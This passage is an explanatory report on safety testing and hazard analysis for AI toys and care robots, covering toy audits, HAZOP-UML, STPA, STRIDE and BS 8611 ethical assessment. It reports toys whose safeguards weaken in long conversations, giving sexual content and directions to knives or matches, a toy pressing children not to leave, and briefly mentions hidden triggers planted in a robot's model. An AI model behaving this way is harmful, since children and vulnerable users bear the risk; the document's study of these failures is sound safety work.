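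When a tester using an eight-year-old's account made a series of statements about self-harm, the Bondu toy responded appropriately and flagged the conversation for the parents. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and raised no flag. The alert system may have evaluated each message separately, so that a question about chemicals looked like curiosity, although it would have alarmed a person who had heard the earlier statements.

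Parents can't easily make up for these failures by reading the transcripts. Common Sense Media's testers found that supposedly real-time notifications arrived late and that the transcripts omitted words without explanation. Makers should test the notifications and transcripts as carefully as the toy's replies, because a parent who receives no alert will assume that nothing happened.

### The same tests a year later

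PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report and again found two that became sexually explicit, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that both toys, which their makers market for children as young as three, treated the user as a child at first but later stopped doing so. The rabbit's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. A parent who tried either toy for 15 minutes would have missed the problem. Murray and colleagues had recommended trying a toy for at least an hour.

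Even an hour of testing may not be enough for the panda, because it has a long-term memory and could resume a conversation a month later. After its safeguards had weakened, switching it off and on did not restore them. R.J. Cross, who worked on both PIRG reports, pointed out that an adult or teenager could have an unsuitable conversation with the toy and a younger child could continue it the next day. A tester who starts afresh with every toy would miss this. The maker could reduce the risk by giving each user a separate memory and letting parents erase it.

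A PIRG associate said in CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping* that all seven toys gave some information about where to find dangerous objects, and two gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The Ebloma ILY Yeti mostly avoided mature content but still suggested where to find dangerous objects, so avoiding one kind of hazard is little evidence that a toy will avoid another.

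ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports improvements in both Kumma and Miko 3. Miko's robot no longer pressed users to stay when they said goodbye, and parents could switch off its chatbot while keeping the built-in games and stories. PIRG had publicised these faults, so the fixes are evidence that outside testing works. They are weaker evidence that the toys have become safer in general, because a company can repair the failures in a published report without looking for others.

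Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested five toys sold on Amazon, using more than 600 prompts, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers Lurking*. All five failed. Most refused direct questions about sex or violence, but ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children’s AI toys and tightens rules for sellers* reports that some discussed sexual topics or acted out violent scenes during pretend play. Many children play pretend with stuffed animals, so this is ordinary use for these products. A maker that tested only direct questions would have gotten reassuring results, but a four-year-old seldom asks such questions.

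Adults did much of this testing, so the results are not a record of harm to children. IBTimes UK makes this point about a plush cat, marketed for children from the age of three, that described historical atrocities in graphic detail to adult researchers working for NBC News. Adults press harder and on darker subjects than most children would, but they also speak clearly and don't wander between a story, a question and a complaint about a sibling, as a child might. Studies with children, such as one from the University of Washington in June 2026, are needed to find out which conversations really occur. They can't replace the adult tests, because no one should try to get explicit replies from a toy while a child is listening.

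### When the model chooses what a robot does

In some robots a language model also selects actions, and a bad choice can injure someone. Hundt and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge robot tasks that involved discrimination, violence or unlawful acts. It makes sense to test this before a model controls a robot's movements. If a model rates locking a resident in her room as acceptable, the designers need another way to stop the robot from doing it.

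Written tasks test whether a model recognises a harmful request much more than whether the robot recognises a harmful situation. Suppose a care robot correctly rejects an instruction to frighten a patient, then accepts an instruction to bring her tea. The second instruction is harmless as written, but following it is dangerous if the tea is boiling and the patient has a tremor. The robot would have to notice the tremor through its camera or know about it from her records.

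Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark (2025) addresses more of this second problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that lets developers compare models, and ASIMOV bases some of its situations on injury records. For example, a record might describe a man of 80 who slipped on a wet bathroom floor while reaching for a towel. A test writer, or another language model, can turn this into a scene in which a robot sees water on the floor and the man asks it to hang the towel on the far wall. The model being tested must decide what the robot should do. The writer can then vary the scene by replacing the water with a loose rug or the man with a toddler.

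Someone also has to decide which answers are acceptable. A simple score is the share of situations in which the model gives an acceptable answer. This makes models easy to compare but, like the 27%, doesn't show severity. If a model is right in 950 of 1,000 scenes, its 50 mistakes could involve badly stacked plates or hot stoves, and a care home couldn't tell which from the score. Makers would do better to set a separate limit on mistakes in scenes that could end in death or serious injury.

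Injury records are useful because they describe real accidents, including combinations of events that would sound far-fetched if an engineer suggested them. But they cover only injuries, mostly in homes without robots. They don't cover a child who told her toy a secret, or a widower who stopped seeing friends because the robot was easier company. A toy like Kumma could do well on every test scene derived from these records and still repeat its worst conversations.

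### What a pass covers

One bad reply proves that a toy can fail, but good replies show only that it handled those particular conversations. Even repeating a question many times gives only limited assurance about rare answers. For example, Curio's toy Grok revealed little to the PIRG team, but Murray and colleagues mention that a friend of a New York Times reporter pressed another Curio toy harder and got it to tell her where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns.

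A computer can generate far more test situations than a person could write. In an invented example, a maker combines 50 topics with five ages, three conversation lengths, direct questions or pretend play, and a memory that is either empty or left by another user. That makes 3,000 conversations. If a third of them last 40 minutes, a human tester would need about 667 hours for that third alone. A second language model playing the child could hold many of these conversations at once and repeat them after each update. This method would have had a reasonable chance of finding the problems with Kumma, the rabbit and the panda.

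However, a person had to think of conversation length and shared memory before the computer could vary them. Generating more scenes inside those categories would not have revealed that Miko 3 confused its name with a shooting game. That mistake began at the microphone, which an automated tester skips if it sends its questions as text. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the Ropet Kamomo's camera unexpectedly took pictures even in the mode meant for minors. The automated tester would have missed this too, because the problem had nothing to do with what the toy says.

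The model that generates the tests may miss the same hazards as the model under test, particularly if both learned from similar text. If neither connects jumping with falling from a window, the generator will not write that scene, and the failure will go undetected. Injury records help because they supply ideas from outside the models. Conversations with nurses, parents and cleaners could do the same for situations that never reach a hospital. Generated tests therefore cover more situations, sometimes vastly more, but mostly of kinds that somebody has already chosen to examine.

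Deliberate tampering is even harder to catch this way. In October 2026, researchers reported hidden triggers planted in a robot's model. With such triggers, a robot can behave normally until a particular cue appears.

In December 2026, Amazon was removing children's AI toys from brands it had not approved, and it requires sellers to meet extra safety and privacy conditions before they can return. It has not explained in detail how it will test the toys. TechRadar's *Amazon acknowledges that AI toys for kids is a dangerous wild west* expresses doubt that testers can work through every scenario for a toy that tries to answer whatever a child asks. New York has chosen a temporary ban instead of relying on tests. WPXI's *Amazon pulls AI toys until proven safe* (2026) reports that a law the governor signed in November bans the sale of AI toys to children for five years.

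Approval would be more reliable if it expired whenever a maker changed the model, the safeguards or the memory. It would also be more reliable for toys with fewer abilities. Miko's switch returns the robot to games and stories that a person can check in full, and TechRadar points to Casio's Moflin, a furry robot that moves and reacts but doesn't speak. A maker that wants free conversation could limit each session to 15 minutes and start the next with an empty memory. The toy would then forget details such as a child's birthday between sessions, but testers would have far fewer possible conversations to cover.

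## Hazard analysis and threat modelling on paper

Conversation tests need a working toy, and by then changes are expensive. Hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, can start while the robot is still a description on paper. Threat modelling is a similar search for who might attack the robot, by what route and to what effect.

The methods reveal different problems, which is easiest to see by applying them to the same robot. This example uses the robot that raised no alarm when Rose fell, and assumes its designers have written down how the alarm should work. The robot detects a fall through its own sensors, the sensors in the flat or Rose's bracelet. It asks her whether she is hurt. If she says she is fine, it cancels the alarm. If she doesn't answer within 30 seconds, it sends an alert with her location to a carer's phone through the home hub and a cloud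 account. The carer then accepts the call.

### Guide words for every step

Engineers in the chemical industry developed HAZOP (short for "hazard and operability") in the 1970s. They combine a quantity such as flow with a guide word such as "more", "less" or "reverse". Combining "flow" with "reverse" prompts them to ask what would happen if the product ran backwards through the pipe. Flow through a pipe does not apply to a robot's conversation with an old woman, so analysts need something else to combine with the guide words.

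Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes the missing quantities from UML, a standard set of diagrams that software engineers draw. One diagram shows the robot's tasks, and the analyst notes the conditions that must hold before, during and after each task. Another shows, in order, the messages between the person and the robot. A message can be a spoken word, a button press or a push on a handle. The analyst combines each condition with six guide words. Each message has 29 possible combinations, which cover its order, timing, sender and receiver, content and any condition attached to it. For each combination that makes sense, the analyst records what could go wrong, how bad it would be, what might cause it and what the designers should do.

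Some rows for Rose's alarm might look like this:

| Part of the alarm | Guide word | What goes wrong | Result | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition: the robot has a link to the hub | No | The robot never checks the link | Nobody receives the alert | Send a regular signal, and warn staff if it stops |
| Message: alert to the carer | Other than | The alert goes to the wrong phone | A previous tenant's daughter ignores it | Make a test call whenever the contact changes |
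| Content: Rose's location | Part of | The flat number is missing | The carer searches the whole building | Don't activate the alarm without a full address |
| Message: "I'm fine" | Before | The robot hears these words on television before it asks its question | It cancels a real alarm | Accept only a reply that follows the question |

The recommendation in the top row resembles one from Guiochet's own work on a robotic walking frame. The frame was to send regular signals to the staff's control panel, which would raise an alarm if they stopped. With such an alarm, the staff of Rose's complex would have known that her robot was cut off, whether or not she had fallen.

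HAZOP-UML is especially good at finding hazards like the wrong phone number, because an analyst working through the table has to ask whether each message could reach the wrong person, even when the question seems dull. In a meeting, people would probably talk about sensors and falls instead.

### Unsafe control when nothing is broken

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the American safety researcher Nancy Leveson, accounts for accidents in which no component has failed. Its handbook, quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), explains that working components can still interact unsafely. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) contrasts STPA with fault tree analysis, an older technique that concentrates on component failures.

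Analysts begin by deciding which losses to prevent, such as a fallen person getting no help. They then draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller acts based on its model of the current situation, and feedback keeps the model up to date. Rose's robot, for example, has a model of where she is and whether she is moving. According to *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015), the loops can extend upwards from the machine to its human operators, then to manufacturing, management and regulation.

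Next, the analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. They check four possibilities for each action. For "send an alert", these could produce the following table:

| How the action is unsafe | Example | How it could happen with every part working |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't take it | No alert after a fall | A sensor in the bed registers weight because Rose left a suitcase there, so the robot's model has her asleep |
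| The robot takes it and this causes a hazard | Alerts when Rose kneels to tidy a drawer | Carers get so many false alarms that they stop hurrying |
| The timing or order is wrong | An alert after 20 minutes | Every groan counts as speech and restarts the 30-second wait |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The robot gives up after one call | Voicemail answers, and the robot treats this as acceptance |

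*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that analysts at this stage don't ask whether a safeguard is already in place. This is sensible, because a team that crosses out the voicemail row because "the bracelet will call too" may later discover that the bracelet also accepts voicemail. The analysts look for causes only in the last step, when they check each loop for flaws in its inputs, its feedback, and the controller's rules and model of the situation.

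The upper loops can reveal hazards that would be easy to miss in a diagram of Rose and her robot. Suppose the manager of the complex cuts the night staff from two carers to one because the robots will call when somebody needs help. Two residents later fall on the same night, and one of them waits an hour. Even a faultless HAZOP-UML table of the alarm could omit this accident, because every alert arrived on time.

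Guiochet objects that STPA treats users as controllers, which he finds unclear for human-robot interaction, and that it doesn't model scenarios of use. The objection has some force here, since Rose controls little while she is lying on the kitchen floor. But she can still cancel the alarm, and she may say she is fine to avoid being a nuisance. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) reports an analysis that used STPA to look for hazardous actions by the user while an assistive robot hands over medicine.

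### What the robot meets outside its task

Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) developed their method in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* after guide words had proved inadequate. In 2011 they held six sessions at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory to analyse a design for a robot waiter. They used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer systems, whose guide words cover services that are missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. The sessions produced some useful safety requirements, such as a proximity sensor on the robot's arm to keep it from hitting the table.

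But the team's discussion kept shifting from the robot's parts to its surroundings. A robot that crosses a café too fast may knock over a chair or a child, and the team couldn't judge the severity without knowing which. None of the guide words prompted them to consider who or what would be there. Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded that they had specified the robot's mission tasks, such as fetching a drink, but had overlooked its non-mission tasks, meaning everything else it must do to avoid hurting anyone in the café. They suspect that these make up most of what such a robot has to do.

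In Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, the team therefore lists what the robot may meet before analysing its internal failures. The list has three parts:

- features of the environment, such as floor surfaces, doors, lighting and temperature
- objects, which the team sorts by shape into points, lines, surfaces and solid bodies, and also by whether they can move
- agents, which are people, animals, other robots and automatic machines

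The categories are abstract because a list of named objects would never end. For each item, the team records how the robot will interact with it, how this could go wrong and what would reduce the risk. In Rose's flat, some of the rows might be:

| What the robot meets | Category | What could go wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cleaner | Person | She wipes the sensors with disinfectant | The robot can't detect a fall |
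| A neighbour's dog | Animal | It stretches out on the kitchen floor | The robot reports a fall, and carers trust it less |
| A full-length mirror | Environmental feature | The robot detects Rose's reflection | The alert gives the wrong room |
| The edge of a rug | Line | A wheel catches on it | The robot can't get close enough to hear her |

A master's student in Bristol drew up a similar list for a robot that guides older people around a care home. It includes pets, mirrors, carpet edges, cleaners, drinks spilt on the robot, and children who play with it. The student brainstormed the list without surveying a care home, and Dogramadzi and colleagues consider it insufficient for a commercial product. It still includes both cleaners and liquid on the robot, but to foresee a weekly wipe with disinfectant, somebody would have to know how the cleaner does her job or ask her.

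### Adding an enemy

These three sets of rows don't include anyone who wants to do harm. Threat modelling fills this gap. A common checklist for it is STRIDE, which originated at Microsoft in the late 1990s and stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

A team starts by drawing the route that data take, in this case from the bracelet and sensors to the robot, the hub, the cloud account and the carer's phone. It marks the places where data pass between parties with different permissions, then considers which of the six threats apply to each part of the diagram. For the alarm, the result might include:

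| Threat | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone or something else) | A device imitates Rose's bracelet | Repeated false alarms |
| Tampering (changing data or software) | An intruder replaces the carer's number in the cloud account | A stranger gets the alert |
| Repudiation (being able to deny an action) | A relative with the shared password mutes the alarm, and the system keeps no record | Nobody can tell why the robot was silent |
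| Information disclosure | Someone reads the alarm history | A burglar learns that Rose is in hospital |
| Denial of service | Someone jams the WiFi | No alert gets out |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining more control than one should have) | A visitor connects to the robot's internal wiring | He can turn off fall detection |

The last row reflects a weakness in many designs. *Robot Hazards* (Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues, 2018) reports that most robots have an external network for users, which typically has some protection, and an internal one that links the sensors, motors and controller. The internal network often lacks even simple authentication, so anyone who can touch the robot may be able to disrupt it. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, but a maker can easily check the claim on its own robot.

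The safety methods were less likely to reveal the burglar than any other hazard. The robot detects the fall, calls for help and stores an accurate record, so no guide word about a late or missing alert leads to this hazard. Rose isn't at home when the harm occurs.

A team that uses STRIDE and concentrates on data can also miss attacks that don't touch the data or software. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, imagines criminals who move cardboard boxes into a delivery robot's path until it detours into an alley, where they steal it. In another scenario, an arsonist replaces fire extinguishers with pictures of them to deceive a surveillance robot. Colledanchise tested this idea on a commercial image-recognition service, which labelled a printout as a fire extinguisher with 94% confidence.

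In a third scenario, a nurse who has permission to train a care robot deliberately teaches it to lift patients in a way that hurts them. Checking her identity wouldn't help, because she is who she claims to be. An environmental survey would include the boxes and the nurse, but its categories don't prompt anyone to ask about people's motives. Colledanchise expects accidental misuse to be more common than any of these attacks, because robots will have more inexperienced or careless users than attackers. He gives no figures, but the cleaner in Rose's building is a good example of such misuse.

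### Causes that fall between two teams

If a company gives the safety tables to one engineer and the STRIDE table to another, both could do their work correctly and still underestimate the danger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Rose can get help by two routes, the robot's alert and the bracelet's own alert, and that each fails once in 100 falls. If the failures are independent, both routes fail in 1/100 × 1/100 of falls, or once in 10,000. Now suppose that both routes use the same cloud account, which is down or compromised for one fall in 1,000. That adds ten missed falls in every 10,000. In the other 9,990, the two routes still fail separately about once. In symbols, with *p* for the failure rate of each route and *c* for that of the account:

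*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*² = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

The total is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the original estimate. As with the hub, adding more routes through the same account would barely help, but adding a third route that doesn't use the account and also fails once in 100 falls would reduce the total to about 11 in a million.

Suppose further that six of the ten account failures are ordinary outages and four are break-ins, and that the company accepts no more than eight missed falls in 10,000. The safety engineer counts the six outages and the one double failure, gets seven and approves the design. The security engineer counts only the four break-ins and also approves it. But the robot misses eleven falls in 10,000, which exceeds the company's limit. The estimate of four break-ins is also the least reliable figure, because a single breach could affect the whole fleet.

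Adding up the two engineers' results would correct this mistake, but it would not reveal causes that arise because a safety problem and a security measure interact. Suppose the security engineer sets the cloud account to lock after ten wrong passwords, a common defence. A stranger tries ten passwords, fails and gives up. To the security engineer, the defence has worked, and the safety engineer has no broken part to investigate. But the account is now locked, so if Rose falls that evening, neither route can deliver an alert.

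STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA by William Young and Nancy Leveson, is meant to find such cases. The team keeps a single list of unsafe control actions and looks for accidental and deliberate causes of each. It would record the suitcase on the bed, the outage, the intruder and the locked account together under "no alert after a fall". It can then look for a remedy that doesn't make another entry worse. For example, the robot could have a separate credential that never locks but can only send alerts.

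The joint method still depends on the losses the team chose at the start. If the only loss is "a fallen person gets no help", the burglar who reads the alarm history will not appear in the analysis. The team would also have to include the loss of Rose's privacy.

### What analysts found on real robots

Guiochet reports the results of HAZOP-UML on three robots. One was the walking frame, called MIRAS, which helps patients in elderly care to stand up, walk and sit down, and which also monitors their health and can raise an alarm. The other two were mobile robot arms for factories. The counts below combine the analyses of conditions and messages:

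| Robot | Deviations the analyst considered | Deviations the analyst worked out | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAS walking frame | 993 | 297 (30%) | 16 |
| PHRIENDS factory robot | 1,694 | 768 (45%) | 21 |
| SAPHARI factory robot | 2,520 | 152 (6%) | 28 |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's work, so even a small company could afford one.

For the walking frame, Guiochet also compared HAZOP-UML with a more conventional workshop, in which a safety analyst discussed possible hazards with robotics experts. HAZOP-UML produced all 16 hazards, and the workshop produced six of them. One of the ten that the workshop missed was that a patient falls and the alarm comes late or not at all, which is what happened to Rose. The HAZOP-UML analyst came across this hazard 24 times in the conditions and messages.

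Another of the ten hazards was that the robot gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Only one deviation led to this hazard, so an analyst who skipped a few rows to save time could have missed it. A further analysis of the robot's operating modes covered 215 deviations and added no new hazards, though Guiochet thinks it can still provide extra causes and recommendations.

Evidence on how far different analysts agree is much weaker. Guiochet had one analyst for each robot and a second person to review the work, so no robot was analysed twice. He describes the three projects as nearly equal in complexity, yet the share of deviations that the analysts worked out ranged from 6% to 45%. The SAPHARI analyst may have skipped repetitions that the PHRIENDS analyst wrote out, the robots may have differed more than the counts suggest, or the analysts may have had different ideas of what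 was worth pursuing. Guiochet accepts that people may interpret a guide word differently, but argues that this doesn't matter as long as they eventually find all the hazards. Giving the same diagrams to two analysts would directly test whether they do.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) combines two methods to analyse hazards in MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that supports patients with limited upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, when radiation prevents staff from holding them. Clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives helped define the procedure. The researchers then used SHARD to look for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to look for unsafe actions as the patient and radiographer interact with the robot.

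Many of the hazards came from poor timing, premature actions and misunderstandings about what the robot was doing, rather than from broken components. This fits the idea behind STPA, but it is partly a result of the method, since analysts who ask about timing in every row will find timing problems. The researchers used the results to write requirements that make the procedure less dependent on people acting at the right moment. Rose's alarm could use a similar requirement, because a robot that treats a carer's silence as acceptance depends on the carer looking at her phone in time.

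Stefanakos and colleagues also warn that an analysis loses much of its value if the finished robot differs significantly from the design. This is a particular risk for social robots because their makers can change the software after the sale. If an update moves Rose's alerts to a different cloud service, the old tables no longer describe the robot accurately. Guiochet's tables are easier to correct because each row refers to a particular element of the diagrams, so an analyst can find the rows that a change affects.

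The trials of Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis were small. At a workshop in 2011, four people spent less than two hours applying it to the robot waiter. They found many hazards and safety requirements, but they needed help from the method's inventors and left one column of the worksheet unused. In work on a search-and-rescue robot, neither the researchers nor their supervisors knew enough about rescue operations to be confident in their list. These trials are evidence that newcomers can use the method with some guidance, but they don't show that it reveals more than other methods, because nobody compared them.

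Dogramadzi and colleagues criticised an earlier analysis of the walking frame for recording no hazards from things unrelated to its task. That criticism seems too harsh for the version Guiochet published in 2016, which includes collisions with bystanders as well as the obstructed medical staff. But it omits pets, wet floors and trailing cables. Guiochet also acknowledges that his diagrams and tables don't explicitly represent conditions such as light level, which can change both what goes wrong and how much it matters. A camera-based fall detector may work in every scenario on paper but fail in Rose's kitchen at night.

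The flaws that researchers found in products on sale give some idea of what STRIDE could have caught. Bondu's administration panel accepted any Google account, and an engineer considering the threat of elevation of privilege would naturally ask whether an outsider could log in there. But matching a checklist to a flaw is much easier after somebody has found it, so this is weak evidence that Bondu's engineers would have noticed it in time.

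### Language models and the hazard table

Filling in hundreds of rows is tedious, so analysts may want to give the job to a language model, though some of it can be automated without one. Guiochet's team built a prototype tool that generated the empty HAZOP tables from the diagrams and compiled the lists of hazards and recommendations as the analyst worked. The hard part is deciding what a combination such as "alert" and "part of" would mean in somebody's home.

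The 2025 framework that quotes the STPA handbook uses a language model in the analysis. The framework is meant to help people complete an STPA study and manage its results, with explicit links for tracing an accident scenario to the hazard it leads to. A model could be useful even if it isn't very accurate. If it suggests ten reasons why an alert might stop too soon and nine are silly, an analyst can reject those in a minute and keep the one about voicemail.

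A full table can look complete even when hazards are missing. Dogramadzi and colleagues already worried that guide words could seem so complete that makers would think they had found every hazard. Having a model fill in the table within minutes is likely to make this worse, particularly if the team reads the rows less carefully than it would have written them. The model may also list a fault in a sensor that the robot doesn't have, and it has no information about how the cleaner in a particular building treats the equipment unless somebody provides it.

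The framework shows one way to build a language model into the procedure, but it doesn't show whether the model finds hazards that people miss. To test that, researchers could give several teams the same diagrams and the same number of hours, with a language model for half of them. Specialists who don't know which teams had the model would then judge the hazard lists. Comparing the lists with the problems that later turn up in people's homes would be better still, because a model can easily make a list longer without making it more useful.

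### Can a list of hazards be complete?

Analysts cannot prove that a list of hazards is complete, because a hazard that nobody thought of leaves no visible gap. Guiochet accepts this and cites earlier arguments that no single technique can find every hazard. Dogramadzi and colleagues say one reason is that nobody can set bounds on everything a robot will encounter during its working life.

They try to avoid the problem by making the categories complete instead. Everything in a room is either part of the background or an object in it, so their scheme has a category for everything. But a team can still miss things within a category. "People" covers everyone who will ever enter Rose's flat, and a team can list "carer" and "visitor" under it without thinking of the cleaner.

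The usual reply is that a structured search still finds more than an unaided discussion. The walking-frame study supports this, since HAZOP-UML found 16 hazards and the workshop found six. Some of the difference may have other causes. The laboratory that ran the comparison had invented the method, and if the workshop was much shorter than the HAZOP-UML study, the extra time alone could account for several of the ten additional hazards. The count also depends on how hazards are divided, but merging the separate entries for falls that the robot causes and falls that it doesn't would still leave 15 against six.

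The robot waiter study fits this reply less well. Its guide words kept the team's attention on the robot's components, and the team noticed the missing surroundings because their discussion strayed from the procedure. Together, the two studies suggest that structure helps most with what is already in the diagram, while open discussion helps find what the diagram leaves out. It would therefore make sense to survey the surroundings first, as Dogramadzi and colleagues propose, then apply the guide words, and to allow digressions at both stages.

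A maker can also estimate roughly how many hazards it has missed by having two teams search for them separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24. Together they have found 23, so they may have missed one. If only six hazards were on both lists, the estimate would be 60, and the teams would have found 32 of them. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

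The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things. Two groups of engineers from the same company, for example, may agree on nearly everything and both forget to consider the cleaner. If the second team were care staff instead, their list would probably be less tidy, but it would differ from the engineers' list in more informative ways.

The law doesn't require a complete list of hazards either. As Dogramadzi and colleagues describe the UK position, makers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and a maker that has left a risk in place may have to show objectively that the harm was not foreseeable. A hazard table that omits the cleaner would be weak evidence for that.

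## Ethical risk assessment and consultation with those affected

An engineer who fills in every hazard table for Rose's alarm can be fairly confident that it will call a carer when she falls. But nothing in the tables would lead the engineer to consider whether Rose's daughter will visit less often once the robot is there, or whether Rose will feel watched in her own kitchen. Ethical risk assessment also looks for harms like these, which can occur without injury and often without the robot failing.

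BS 8611, the British standard that defines ethical harm, is a guide to ethical risk assessment. BSI, the British standards body, published it in 2016 and revised it in 2023. According to Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, the 2016 edition is guidance, not a code of practice. It lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, addiction, loss of privacy and loss of jobs. The standard also has advice on reducing each risk and checking that the remedy works.

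A team using this method lists the ethical hazards, judges how likely and severe each harm would be, chooses a mitigation (a measure that makes the harm less likely or less serious), and decides how to verify that it works. For a robot that reminds Rose about her pills, one hazard is that she feels nagged and stops listening. The team might let her choose the wording and the times. To verify that this helps, the team could ask her about the reminders after a month and count how many she ignored.

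### Assessing a teddy bear that nobody has built

Winfield and Winkle tried the method on RoboTed, the imaginary bear with a cloud chatbot and a child-minding mode. They based it on a robot bear in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, but reduced its abilities to be closer to current technology. They found 13 hazards, of which two were physical, five psychological, three related to privacy and security, and three environmental. The table lists some of them. Their own tables end with the mitigation, so the checks in the last column are only illustrations.

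| Hazard | Risk | Level | Mitigation | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep the chatbot from using language that suggests feelings | Ask children in a trial whether the bear likes them |
| Overtrust by the child | She can't tell when her parents are listening | High | Announce the child-minding mode and use the parents' own voices | See whether children can tell which mode is on |
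| Weak security | Hackers reach the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and good password protection | Pay outsiders to try to break in |
| Privacy | Someone steals images and recordings | Medium | Delete personal data at once, in a way that an auditor can confirm | Have an auditor search the servers |
| Unrepairability | One fault ends the bear's life | Medium | Replaceable parts, especially the battery | Ask a local repair shop to change the battery |

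The child's overtrust can harm her even when her parents aren't listening. While the bear is operating by itself and nobody can hear, she may tell it something she wants her parents to know but is too embarrassed to tell them herself. An engineer who thinks of privacy only as preventing leaks would probably miss this.

The assessment also led to changes in the design. To limit obsessive play, Winfield and Winkle suggest that the bear could announce that it needs to sleep. They also want it to keep a log of its actions for investigators, which conflicts with deleting personal data immediately. Their compromise is to store only the last few hours of the log and keep it only inside the bear.

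The ratings are less convincing because Winfield and Winkle introduce them as likelihoods and don't rate severity separately. They rate both tripping over the bear and a battery fire as "medium", though a trip usually causes a bruise and a fire could burn down the house. The definition of ethical risk in BS 8611 includes severity, so a team would do better to rate both likelihood and severity for each hazard.

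At least five of the 13 hazards, including weak security, were not among the 20 listed in the standard. A team that considered only those 20 might have overlooked hackers.

### What talking toys have done since

Several of these predictions now look accurate. The mitigation for weak security addresses two of Eiliko's faults, its unencrypted connections and weak passwords. But it would not have added Eiliko's missing login checks or prevented unauthorized access to Bondu's administration panel. A team could have encrypted connections, strengthened passwords and marked the hazard as dealt with while still exposing every child's conversations, which is a good reason to have someone outside the team verify the result.

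Winfield and Winkle were also right to ask for deletion that an auditor can confirm, since Energize Lab kept audio it had promised to delete. However, their assessment covers the theft of private data but not the maker's own handling of it, such as Energize Lab's household profiles or the access that all of Bondu's staff had to transcripts.

Addiction was a real hazard, and at least one product made it worse. Miko's robot used to press children to stay when they said goodbye, which is the opposite of a bear that says it needs to sleep.

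The assessment's largest omission is what the bear might say. RoboTed talks through a chatbot, but Winfield and Winkle worried only about words suggesting feelings. They listed no hazard like Kumma's sexual conversations or Miko 3's suggestion that a child jump from a roof. The gap was understandable in 2020, but it means a maker who puts a new language model into an old toy can't rely on the old assessment.

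They also foresaw that a child could be distressed if the bear changed or failed, and that faults could shorten the bear's life. They proposed a repair manual for local workshops. Such a manual would not have kept Moxie working, because Moxie failed when its maker closed and no workshop could have replaced the company's servers.

Such a comparison can easily give the assessment too much credit, because a hazard as broad as "weak security" will match almost any breach. A stricter test is whether a maker who followed the advice would have prevented the harm. Encryption, confirmed deletion and a limit on playing time would have helped in some of these cases, but nothing in the assessment would have prevented the harm from Kumma.

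### Repeating the exercise on a real toy

Winfield and colleagues later assessed the plush toy Purrble. They left out ordinary toy hazards such as loose eyes, because its maker, Sproutel, told them it had certificates for those. Of the 12 hazards they found, none concerned privacy or security, since the toy is offline and stores no data. But seven were psychological, compared with five for RoboTed, so removing the technology that an intruder could exploit did not reduce the number of psychological hazards.

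Some of the harms would arise indirectly. Other children may come to see Purrble as a sign of mental health problems and bully its owner. It may also disrupt a foster family, or a child may spend less time with her siblings. Winfield and colleagues say that BS 8611 alone would not easily have revealed these risks. They credit the discovery to co-authors with experience in fields such as psychology, ethics and the design of technology for people. Who is on the team may therefore matter more than the checklist they use.

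A mitigation could itself cause harm, so a team needs to assess its mitigations as well as the original product. For example, Winfield and colleagues suggest limiting a child's time with Purrble so that she doesn't become dependent on it. If she already is, taking the toy away after 20 minutes could cause the anxiety that the limit is meant to prevent.

They rated the risk to family relationships "L/M/H" (low, medium or high) because it depends on the family. They gave a low to medium rating to the risk that adults would use the toy as a quick fix for deeper problems, partly because few people owned it yet. They expect to need a new assessment if sales grow or people other than children start using it.

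### Asking nurses, patients and relatives

A design team can't always supply the missing knowledge itself. In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022) applied BS 8611 to PfleKoRo, a German project that is developing a robot to help nurses turn and hold bedridden patients. The robot uses a KUKA arm, so it looks more industrial than a companion robot, but it responds to speech and touches people who can't move away.

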